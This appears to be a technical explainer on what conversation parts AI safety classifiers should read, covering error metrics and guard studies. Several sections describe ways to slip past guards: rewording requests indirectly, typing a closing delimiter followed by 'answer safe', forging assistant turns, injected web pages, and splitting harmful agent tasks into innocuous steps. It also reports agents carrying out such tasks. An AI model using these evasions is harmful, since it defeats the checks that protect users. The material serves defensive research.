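# What a dialogue safety classifier should read: user messages, assistant responses, retrieved documents and tool results

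## What a dialogue safety classifier is given and how it is measured

A dialogue safety classifier, or guard, is a model that reads a conversation between a person and an AI assistant and labels some part of it as safe or unsafe. Most guards are language models that run separately from the assistant. Some are activation probes, small classifiers that read the assistant model's internal activity instead of its text. Companies add guards because training an assistant to refuse harmful requests does not always work, as Karne (2026) notes in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. When a guard flags something, the system may block the answer, stop it partway or pass the conversation to a human reviewer.

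The designer of a safety classifier has to decide how much of the conversation it will read. It could read only the user's messages, both the user's messages and the assistant's answers, or everything, including web pages the assistant looked up.

### The parts of a transcript

A transcript is the ordered record of a conversation, and it usually includes more than what the user and the model say. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that identifies its source. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from whoever built the application. Most people call these two together the system prompt. User messages come from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs such as a search engine.

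These parts usually appear in the same order. The system prompt comes first, followed by the user's message. The assistant then either answers or sends a message to a tool, which is a tool call. The application runs the tool, adds the tool result to the conversation as a new message, and invokes the assistant again, repeating this until the assistant ends its turn. Retrieved documents, meaning text from a search index or database, can arrive as tool results, or the application can insert them into the prompt before the assistant starts. Some models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, though the user may see a summary of it.

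A message's role label doesn't reliably show who wrote it. OpenAI lets developers send "assistant" messages that the assistant never wrote, so a classifier that relies on those messages is partly relying on the developer. The assistant also doesn't always receive the full conversation, because ChatGPT shortens conversations that are too long for the model to process.

A guard can read only what exists when it runs. An input classifier runs before the assistant answers, so it can read the request and the earlier turns but not the reply. Later checks can read more. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, allows checks at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool response and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview and apply only to agents, which are assistants that act through tools. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* lists five stages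 for NeMo Guardrails, a software library for adding such checks: input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output. Input and output checks are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*.

A guard can also run while the assistant is still writing. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measure the timing by k, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reply that the guard has received. This number ranges from zero, when the guard has only the prompt, to the length of the full reply. Their monitor scores the unfinished reply at a series of checkpoints and stops it at the first "harmful" verdict. Waiting for the full reply gives a guard the most evidence, but the system may then discard an answer it has already spent compute generating.

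Some detectors score a session only after it has finished and send alerts to an analyst, so they can find an attack but not prevent it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors of this kind.

### Input view and target

The input view is the set of transcript parts that the classifier receives. The target is the part it judges, and the rest of the view is context. For example, *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks replies in progress. The guard receives the user's query as context and the reply so far as the target, with instructions to judge "the CURRENT AGENT RESPONSE only".

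With these two terms we can write any such classifier as a score, s(view, target), which the system compares with a threshold θ. It flags the target when

s(view, target) ≥ θ

and lets it pass otherwise. The score comes from the model. The threshold is a choice of the people who deploy it, and they can move it without retraining anything.

Changing what a guard's labels apply to can make a large difference to its error rate, even when the base model stays the same. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of guards for AI companions, compares two versions of one guard, both trained from the same base model on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. One version learned from whole conversations, the other from examples cut to the first turn where something went wrong. The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, was 45.9% for the first and 27.1% for the second, which is still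 high for practical use.

A classifier can be given different inputs while being asked to detect the same thing. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) gives each turn (a user message and its reply) two scores, each with its own threshold. The score g is based on the turn alone, and G is based on the turn and everything before it. The paper focuses on harmful conversations in which g stays below its threshold at every turn but G reaches its threshold at some point. No single turn reveals the harm in these conversations, so a guard needs the history to detect it.

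### A conversation about home alarms

Suppose a user asks an assistant how the common kinds of home alarm differ. The assistant lists three kinds and the general weaknesses of each. The user writes, "Say more about the second." The assistant runs a search, retrieves a web page on that kind of alarm and summarises it. Then the user writes, "Now make me a plan for my neighbour's house." The target is this last message, which the assistant has not yet answered.

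| Input view | What the classifier reads | What it can make of the last message |
|---|---|---|
| Last user message | The request for a plan | Very little. The plan could be for a garden or a party. |
| All user messages | Also the question about alarms and "say more about the second" | The plan probably concerns alarms, but nothing in view explains what "the second" was. |
| User and assistant messages | Also the list of alarms with their weaknesses, and the longer answer | The user wanted more on an alarm whose weaknesses the assistant had just described. A plan for a break-in is now a plausible reading. |
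| Everything | Also the system prompt, the search and the web page | The system prompt may show that the assistant works for an alarm installer, which makes the request look ordinary. The web page adds text by a stranger. |

Even the full record does not show whether the user is planning a burglary, because someone helping an elderly neighbour choose an alarm could write exactly the same words. The assistant's next reply would make this clearer, since an installation plan looks nothing like a burglary plan, but an input classifier has to decide before that reply exists.

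The narrowest view in the table is used in practice. In the chat interface that Microsoft documents for the older version of its Foundry portal, the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm check the latest user message by default. Developers can mark documents in the prompt for separate checks.

### Why more context can help or hurt

Earlier messages can change what a request means, and *DailySafe* (2026) measures this effect. It uses 60 everyday cases, each in two versions, with one earlier user message edited so that a danger is either present or absent. In one case, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 m, and the user says the vehicle is 2.26 m tall in one version and 2.00 m in the other. The final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies are identical in both versions. Four assistant models went along with the plan in 3% to 17% of trials when the danger was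 present and in 71% to 85% when it was absent.

The four models were assistants, not guards, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, also graded all the replies. But whatever the exact figures, a guard that reads only the final request receives the same input in both versions, so it must give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them.

The relevant history may even be in another conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in later chats when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained the model to make better use of earlier messages. The company reports that safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others, on deliberately difficult internal tests of long single conversations.

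The argument against giving a classifier more text is that the added text can mislead it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested classifiers with and without retrieved documents. Adding the documents changed the verdict on users' requests in 10.9% of cases on average and the verdict on assistants' replies in 8.4%. Most of these changes were from a correct verdict to an incorrect one.

Added text can also be hostile. The web page in the alarm example might contain a line telling any automated reader that the conversation is an approved training exercise. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in outside content, and a guard built on a language model may obey it, as an assistant might. The Decoder reports that Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code, its coding agent, because of this risk. The classifier misses any evidence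 in those results, but nobody can use a web page or a file to send it instructions directly.

### Measuring the errors

Researchers count errors to find out which view works better. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses, so a recall of 90% means a false negative rate of 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guards, notes that false negatives expose users to unsafe content, while false positives block safe content and make the product worse to use.

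Evaluators have to decide what counts as a flag. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, counts a case as flagged only if the service recommends some action, such as blocking or review by a moderator, and not if it merely records the message.

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, so recall is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. Evaluators usually fix the false positive rate first. Karne sets each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then measures recall at that setting. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set their exchange classifier, which judges a reply together with the conversation that produced it, to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat traffic. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a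 trial run.

Rates this low may seem excessive until one does the arithmetic. Take 100,000 conversations of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. There are 100 harmful conversations, and the classifier catches 90 of them. There are also 99,900 harmless ones, and it flags 999 of those. So out of 1,089 flags only 90 are right, about 8%. This last figure is the precision, the share of flags that are correct. With π for the share of harmful cases,

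precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

The next table keeps recall at 90% and changes the other two numbers.

| Harmful share | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 47.4% |

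The first row is a typical balanced test set, on which the classifier looks nearly perfect. In the third row, perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while cutting false positives to a tenth would raise it to 47.4%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) reaches the same 47.4% for fraud defences and recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible harm rates, because nobody knows the true rate exactly.

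Real rates can be lower than any in the table. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At a rate of 0.01%, fewer than one in a hundred flags from the classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be correct.

Abbasi and colleagues find the same problem in detectors trained to spot hijacked agents. With attacks in 2% of sessions, one of their detectors raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. Precision depended heavily on which harmless sessions were in the test. It was 11.7% with ordinary sessions and 3.9% with sessions chosen to be hard to tell from attacks.

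Each of these figures applies to a single threshold. To compare classifiers across all thresholds, many studies use AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at each threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1. Random guessing scores about the share of harmful cases in the test set, a baseline given in *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020).

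An AUPRC score has to be compared with its baseline, the score expected from random guessing, which equals the share of harmful cases in the test set. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues report that one guard scores 0.052 when it has only the prompt. About 3.6% of the test cases are harmful, so this is barely better than guessing. On a test set with 1 harmful case in 1,000, the same score would be about fifty times the baseline. AUPRC scores from test sets with different shares of harmful cases are therefore not directly comparable.

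The main alternative is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 however rare harm is, which makes AUROC easier to compare, but it can be high even when most alerts are false. The detector with 12.2 false alerts for each true one had an AUROC of 0.879. Many researchers therefore prefer AUPRC for rare harms, but *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUPRC is not better in general and can favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common, at the expense of other groups. A team choosing between two input views for a deployed guard would do better to compare recall at the false positive rate it can accept.

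## Which part of the conversation the verdict is about

A guard may read many turns but classify only one, so its developer has to specify which one, either in the guard's instructions or through the labels on its training data.

Researchers studied whether a verdict needs the surrounding turns before today's assistants existed. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had people try to write offensive messages that a classifier would miss, and concluded that whether a message is offensive depends critically on the dialogue around it. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) got more mixed results from Wikipedia discussions in *Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?*. In one of their experiments, 5% of posts received the opposite label when annotators could not see the previous post and the discussion's title, but they found no evidence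 that this context made classifiers more accurate.

Users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it, so a request and an answer can be harmful in different ways. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) criticised the moderation tools of the time for ignoring this difference.

### A verdict on one role

Llama Guard, Meta's first guard of this kind, uses the same model to judge user and assistant messages, with a small change to the prompt's wording. The prompt contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to check either the "User" or the "Agent" messages for unsafe content. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct verdict is "safe" for the user and "unsafe" for the assistant.

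Meta's red team (staff who look for ways to make models misbehave) labelled 13,997 prompt-response pairs to train the guard, judging the prompt and the response separately. They marked 6,769 prompts and 7,447 responses as unsafe, so at least 678 pairs combine a safe prompt with an unsafe response. The responses included refusals, which means the training data also contained unsafe prompts with safe responses.

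With the first Llama Guard template, printed in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the model assesses the role, which covers all of that role's messages. From Llama Guard 2 onwards, Meta asks for a verdict on "ONLY THE LAST" message of the role. In a long conversation, the first wording can keep the assistant's side "unsafe" because of one bad answer near the start, however careful its later answers are. The newer wording lets the guard judge each message as it arrives.

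The role being judged also determines what the guard may read. Meta's instructions for Llama Guard 4 require including the user's input when the guard judges the assistant's reply, because it provides important context. They require leaving out the assistant's reply when the guard judges the user.

Llama Guard's original policy allows an assistant to explain how crime-prevention systems work, as long as it does not explain in detail how to defeat them. In the alarm example, the list of alarms with their general weaknesses would probably pass, and so would an installation plan, but a plan for getting past the neighbour's alarm would not.

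Whether a reply is acceptable can depend on the request. When a user hints at an intention to self-harm, Llama Guard's policy considers a reply inappropriate if it does not direct them to health resources, even if it is entirely supportive. A guard that judges only the reply still has to read the request to apply that rule.

### Separate verdicts for the user and the reply

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 guard can judge both the user's input and the assistant's response in a single pass. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a default output of three lines: a verdict on the input, a verdict on the response if there is one, and a list of violated categories. A similar template in NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates* asks for the same three fields in JSON.

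A single pass is convenient, but the guard then has the reply in its input when it classifies the user's messages, which Meta's instructions forbid. If the assistant answers the request for a plan with instructions for a break-in, the guard may treat the request as more sinister than it was. An operator can avoid this by running the guard once before the assistant answers and keeping that verdict for the user's messages.

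The two verdicts share one category list, so if a user makes a threat and the assistant's reply leaks someone's address, the output lists both categories without recording which message each one applies to. The default prompt also includes an instruction to determine whether the reply is a refusal, but the output format has no line for the answer. An operator who wants to separate refused requests from answered ones has to infer refusals from the two verdicts, but a "safe" reply to an "unsafe" request could also be a harmless answer to part of the question.

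### Intent and content

Labels can also describe what happened instead of who spoke. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) give every conversation two yes-or-no labels for each category of harm. Intent means an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and content means that harmful material appears. Both labels cover the full conversation.

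The label for the user's intent can differ from the label for the assistant's response. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows intent to harass, whether or not the assistant writes it. If a user asks for a summary of a public forum thread, the request shows no such intent, even if people turn out to be using the thread to organise abuse against a real person and the summary repeats it.

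When only the intent label is positive, somebody usually tried to get harmful material and the assistant refused. When only the content label is positive, harmful material appeared after a harmless request. When both are positive, the system has failed if it produced or passed on the material, but not if the user pasted it in. The labels do not distinguish these two cases, so an investigator also needs to know where the material came from.

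Berlin and Swanda also compute a combined label:

combined = intent OR content

This is useful for counting conversations that involve harm. But it doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmful responses, so a refused request and a harmful answer to an innocent question both get the label 1.

Intent is often hard to judge. Berlin and Swanda, at Cisco, wrote a long rulebook for each category (the one for harassment is over 300 lines) and had several models apply it to WildChat conversations. Three leading models still disagreed 191 times across the two labels. The researchers checked a sample of these cases by hand and found that most were ambiguous, and that a person could settle them only by first deciding how suspicious to be of users. The request "Now make me a plan for my neighbour's house" is ambiguous in the same way.

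Content is not necessarily easier to judge than intent. With a one-paragraph definition of harassment, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 disagreed about intent in 24.1 conversations per 1,000 and about content in 47.2. The full rulebook cut these rates to 1.0 and 1.5 per 1,000. But models can agree and still be wrong. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, a revised version of the harassment rulebook still missed 48% of the harassment cases.

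The simplest scheme labels the exchange as a whole. Berlin and Swanda's example is BeaverTails, a question-answer dataset whose annotators gave each pair a single set of harm labels. That is enough to decide whether an exchange belongs in a training set, but much less useful for working out later whether the user or the assistant was at fault.

### Refusals, corrections and harmful documents

The next table applies these schemes to four variations on the alarm conversation.

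| What happens | Last user message | Last reply | Intent / content | One label for the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks how to get past the neighbour's alarm, and the assistant refuses | Unsafe | Safe | 1 / 0 | Depends on the annotators' rule |
| An installer asks for an installation plan, and the assistant explains how to defeat the alarm | Safe | Unsafe | 0 / 1 | Unsafe |
| The installer questions that answer, and the assistant withdraws it | Safe | Safe | 0 / 1 | Safe, though the exchange before it was unsafe |
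| The web page explains how to defeat the alarm, and the assistant leaves this out of its plan | Safe | Safe | 0 / 1 | Depends on whether the page counts |

The first row is a common source of mistakes. If the system blocks every exchange that contains a harmful request, it will also block the refusals, and in a conversation about suicide it could remove the message that directs someone to help. A refusal may also repeat the request's harmful words. In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instruct a model that checks replies to count a statement of safety policy as safe even if it mentions harmful words as examples.

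Corrections are harder to label, because the right label depends on how much of the conversation it covers. Under one of Zhu and colleagues' scoring guides, a reply that identifies and corrects harmful advice from an earlier turn counts as harmless. *DailySafe* scores the assistant over the whole conversation, and a later correction does not erase the earlier failure. These rules are compatible, because the corrected answer is safe but the conversation still contains an unsafe one.

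*DailySafe* has a further rule about time: later evidence does not make an earlier reply unsafe. The judge may use only what the assistant could have known at that turn. If yₜ is 1 when reply t is unsafe and 0 when it is safe, the scheme amounts to

yₜ = judge(reply t, given the conversation up to turn t)

Y = the largest of y₁, y₂, …, y_T

where Y is the label for the whole conversation and T is the number of replies. Suppose the user in the alarm example reveals, three turns later, that they plan to break in. The assistant's first list of alarms stays safe. Its next reply has to take the plan into account, and if it doesn't, that reply is unsafe and so is the conversation.

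This is a fair way to judge an assistant, which cannot see later turns when it responds. It is less suitable for judging a user, who knew from the start why they were asking. Berlin and Swanda's intent label is better for judging users because it draws on evidence from every turn.

The last row of the table involves a third source of text, a web page. Llama Guard's role setting has only two values, User and Agent, so a harmful page gets no verdict of its own unless the assistant repeats it. Some applications paste retrieved documents into the user's message, and then a verdict on the user may actually be about a page someone else wrote. The content label does register the page, but it is positive whether the assistant copied the dangerous passage or left it out, so a system that blocked replies on that label alone would block a good installation plan.

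Each label should be stored with the source of the content it applies to: user, assistant, document or tool. This matters more when the assistant can take actions, because a prompt injection can turn a harmless request into a harmful action, which then needs its own label.

### What each label can justify

A classifier used to block replies needs to judge the reply itself, because judging the user's message instead would also block refusals of harmful requests.

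Before the assistant answers, the system can use a verdict on the user to reject the request or to add a warning to the assistant's prompt, for example that the plan may be for a break-in. A warning suits ambiguous requests because a mistaken one does little harm. If the user is in fact an installer, the assistant might ask what the plan is for but would still provide it.

Acting against an account requires evidence of the user's intent. A harmful response alone should not count against the user, who may only have asked a question that the assistant answered badly. Operators also differ on whether to act on intent at all. As Berlin and Swanda point out, a consumer chatbot may only need to keep harmful content from reaching people, since asking is not itself a violation. A company might prefer to log every attempt, even those the assistant refused, so that its security team can investigate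 repeat abusers.

Even a good intent classifier is weak grounds for suspending users automatically. When harm is rare, most of its flags will be wrong, as the arithmetic on precision showed. Repeated flags on the same user add less evidence than independent ones would, because the classifier can repeat the same mistake. For example, it could wrongly flag a locksmith every working day for asking about alarms. Someone should therefore read the conversations before closing the account.

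A combined label or a single label for the exchange can justify hiding a conversation or sending it to a reviewer. The reviewer then has to work out who was responsible.

### Marking where the transcript begins and ends

All of these schemes require the guard to distinguish its own instructions from the text it is classifying. Developers usually separate the two by placing delimiters before and after the transcript. Llama Guard and Nemotron 3.5 both put one line at the start of the conversation and another at the end, and Llama Guard's final instruction comes after the closing line.

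Berlin and Swanda go further by putting separate, unique delimiters around the rulebook and the conversation, and telling the model to treat the text inside as data and ignore any attempt there to change its role. *DailySafe* gives its judge a similar instruction, which also covers text in images.

Delimiters reduce confusion, but they aren't secure. Meta notes that Llama Guard's markers are normal text, not special tokens, so a user could type the closing line and follow it with an instruction to answer "safe". Inan and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection might alter or bypass the guard's behaviour. Llama Guard's template also marks each speaker with an ordinary word, "User" or "Agent". Unless the application checks for this, a user could write a fake assistant turn inside their own message, and the guard might then attribute the user's text to the assistant.

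## Reading only the user's messages

Some guards read only the user's messages, either the latest one or all of them so far. They do not read the assistant's replies, retrieved documents or tool results.

### The case for checking the request first

The main advantage of reading only the user's messages is that the guard can finish before the assistant writes anything. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) points out that once harmful text exists, someone may already have seen, logged or copied it. The argument is stronger for agents, because a single response can run code, write files or call an outside service before any check on the response can act.

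Developers get this advantage only if they make the assistant wait for the check to finish. In OpenAI's software for building agents, input checks run alongside the assistant by default. This saves time, but the assistant may already have used tokens or run tools before the check flags a message. OpenAI recommends running the check first when starting the agent would be too costly or risky.

Reading only the user's messages also takes little compute. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that the full text of a conversation grew steadily with every round, while the user's side stayed short. Judging replies requires more compute. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced an input classifier and a smaller output classifier with one exchange classifier, compute use rose by about 50%. An input classifier alone would use less than either system.

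A guard that reads only the user's messages can't be misled by the assistant's wording. If an attacker gets the assistant to write that a request is authorised, the guard never sees that sentence. Huang and colleagues found that an earlier assistant reply misled GPT-5.2 in about 14% of turns across 150 WildChat conversations. They retested most of these cases with unrelated text in place of the replies, and the problem disappeared every time. A guard may be less susceptible, because GPT-5.2 was continuing the conversations rather than judging them.

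But the attacker does write everything that this guard reads, and can choose the wording with care.

### The same request in softer words

Karne measured how much the wording matters by comparing three versions of each of 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. The indirect version implies the aim, as in Karne's example of asking how a character in a story might take advantage of an elderly neighbour. The direct version states the aim plainly, in this case by asking how to take money from an elderly woman without her noticing. The blunt version also spells out the harm, here by demanding a foolproof plan to rob an old lady.

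Two language models checked that all three versions asked for the same thing, and two people checked a sample of 100. One person thought the request stayed the same in 97% of cases, and the other in all of them. The two people usually identified the indirect version correctly but often confused the direct and blunt ones, so comparing indirect wording with the other two is more reliable than comparing direct with blunt.

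Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version every time but answered a softer one. A guard matters most for these 344, because the model's own refusals don't cover them.

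Four guards then judged the same requests, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless WildChat prompts.

| Guard | Indirect requests flagged | Direct requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged | Recall on the 340 answered indirect requests | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 47% | 177 |
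| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 55% | 153 |

Every guard flagged the fewest requests in the wording that Gemma answered most often. An ordinary benchmark can miss this. Llama Guard 3 scores well on the blunt requests, but Gemma refused nearly all of those.

Karne gave the guards in this study only the text of the request, and the three detectors that used Gemma's internal activity also ran on the request. Other models and human annotators read the responses, but only to decide whether Gemma had complied and whether the response was harmful. The results therefore apply to prompt-only screening, and the study doesn't test whether a guard that also read the responses would have caught what these guards missed.

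Accepting more false alarms helps some guards much more than others. At a false positive rate of 10%, WildGuard missed only 39 of the 344 requests, while Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. That rate means flagging one harmless request in ten, which would be too many for most products. The results also depend on which harmless traffic is used to set the thresholds. When Karne set them on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations, the four guards missed between 258 and 330 requests.

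Combining guards did little. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors in the study, keeping each pair to the same 1% budget. Flagging a request when either monitor flagged it never beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging the two scores helped for only one pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 133 requests. The problem also persisted when Qwen3-32B replaced Gemma as the assistant, with the best guard missing 195 of 470 such requests.

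A question about a character in a story may simply be a milder request, in which case the guards were right to let it through. Karne's counterargument is that the answers were harmful. Two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests, and human annotators rated nearly all of a sample harmful. However, the graders and annotators compared each answer with the original request, not with the softened wording that Gemma received. Their ratings show that the answers would help someone with the original aim, but not that most people who send the softened wording have that aim, and a prompt-only guard can judge only by the wording.

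### Why the model and the guards fail together

Karne proposes that Gemma and the guards both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne examined their activations, the numbers a model uses to represent text internally. The difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts gives a rough scale of how harmful the model rates a request. The 344 requests scored lower in the version Gemma answered than in the blunt version, by 3.8 standard deviations on Gemma's scale and 2.1 on Qwen3Guard's.

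A detector that reads Gemma's activations therefore has the same weakness as Gemma. Two activation probes and a similar third detector each missed between 259 and 270 of the 344 requests, while three of the four text guards missed fewer.

The overlap could also arise because Gemma answers the milder kinds of request and the guards flag the more serious kinds, whatever the wording. Karne checked this by splitting the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. Taken together, the four text guards caught a larger share of the requests Gemma refused than of those it answered in every category, though the difference was small in some.

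Karne also took indirect requests that Gemma had answered and, without changing their text, added the average difference between an indirect and a blunt request to Qwen3Guard's activations. The share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, while a random change of the same size left it at 26%. When Karne calculated the difference from harmless requests only, adding it raised the share to 96%. Much of the verdict therefore seems to depend on bluntness itself. Karne tried this on only one guard, though, and treats the result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof of it.

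### Retraining a guard to ignore wording

If guards rely too much on wording, training them on varied wording should help. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, resetting the threshold each time to give a 1% false positive rate.

| Training examples | Recall on answered indirect requests | False positives on indirect harmless requests | False positives on harmless requests with alarming words | Average recall on 24 other benchmarks |
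|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

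Training the guard on harmful requests in three wordings raised recall to 98%, but it also began to flag harmless requests that were phrased indirectly, because every indirect request in its training data was labeled "unsafe". Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings mostly fixed this and left recall at 89%.

The remaining problem was false positives on harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Training with more examples of such requests, and a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless text, halved these false positives to 4.8%, which is still twelve times the original guard's rate.

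Karne also tried a more obvious remedy, adding 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models wrongly refuse. False positives on alarming words barely changed, and recall on the other benchmarks fell from 55% back to 44%. OR-Bench's prompts are mostly indirect, as are many attempts to talk a model into something harmful, so the guard apparently learned to treat that style as harmless.

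The 89% probably overstates the retrained guard's recall, because the training and test requests went through the same rewriting process. Its 55% recall on benchmarks not used in its training better indicates how it would handle new phrasing. The same training raised Llama Guard 3's recall on answered indirect requests from 5% to 90%, but its false positives on alarming words also rose, from 1.6% to nearly 30%. How much retraining increases false positives therefore depends heavily on the guard.

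### Adding the user's earlier messages

Karne's requests were all single messages. In a longer conversation, a guard can also read the user's earlier messages without reading the assistant's responses. Qiu and Li (2026) compared the two approaches in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*.

Their detector turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and measures how far it is from a set of prototypes, which are the centres of clusters of known harmful and harmless texts. With d_h for the distance to the nearest harmful prototype and d_b for the distance to the nearest harmless one,

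score = exp(−d_h / T) / (exp(−d_h / T) + exp(−d_b / T))

where T controls how sharply the score reacts to the difference between the distances. The score is above one half when the text is closer to a harmful prototype.

Qiu and Li tested the detector on 896 conversations, 63% of them harmful. The attackers had disguised words with a cipher and spread their instructions over several messages. Qiu and Li counted a conversation as flagged if the detector flagged it at any turn.

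| What the detector reads at each turn | Accuracy | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current user message | 77.2% | 6.3% | 51.2% |
| All user messages so far | 89.3% | 4.2% | 22.0% |

Most of the gain came from fewer false positives. The false positive rate fell from 28.6% to zero in ordinary conversations, and from 75% to 45% in conversations that contained harmful or toxic words but had a harmless aim.

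The improvement appeared in five of the six versions of the detector that Qiu and Li tested, which came from successive stages of training. Those five were 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate with the user's history, while the first version flagged every conversation with or without it. Part of the gain may come from the thresholds, which were set in tests on complete requests. A full history resembles a complete request more closely than a single message does. The dataset also contains no assistant replies, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a guard loses by not reading them.

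Sheta and colleagues got the opposite result with one of their two models. Their detector computes how training a model to begin its answer with "Sure" would change the model's parameters, then compares this change with the one that known harmful prompts produce. They tested it on 537 human-written multi-turn attacks and 2,000 WildChat conversations of similar length. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.81 when the detector scored each user message separately and kept the highest score, and 0.74 when it read all the user's messages joined together. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from harmful ones.

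With Qwen2.5 7B, the joined messages did slightly better, at 0.59 against 0.56, although both scores are close to chance. Dilution is not a general rule, so developers have to test both views with the detector and model they will deploy. They also need to test on realistic harmless conversations. Sheta and colleagues found that a threshold that flagged 9% of synthetic harmless conversations flagged 91% of harmless conversations from WildChat.

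### Harmful tasks split into ordinary steps

Agents give attackers another way to spread out a request. For *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built 2,653 tasks that split a harmful goal into steps that look like routine debugging or maintenance. They gave four guards the first step, then the first two, and so on, without showing them anything the agent did.

| Guard | First step | First two steps | First three steps | All steps |
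|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The percentages are the share of harmful tasks that each guard flagged. Guards flagged more tasks when they could see earlier steps, but even with all of those steps, the best guard missed nearly three-quarters of the tasks. Size made little difference, since the three sizes of Qwen3Guard ended within about a percentage point of each other. The agents often went ahead with the harmful tasks. Claude Code, running the Qwen3-Coder model, behaved harmfully in 73.6% of them, according to a model that judged the full record.

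Feng and colleagues don't report how often the guards flagged harmless tasks. Some of the rise from the first step to the last could come from guards flagging longer inputs more often, whether or not they are harmful.

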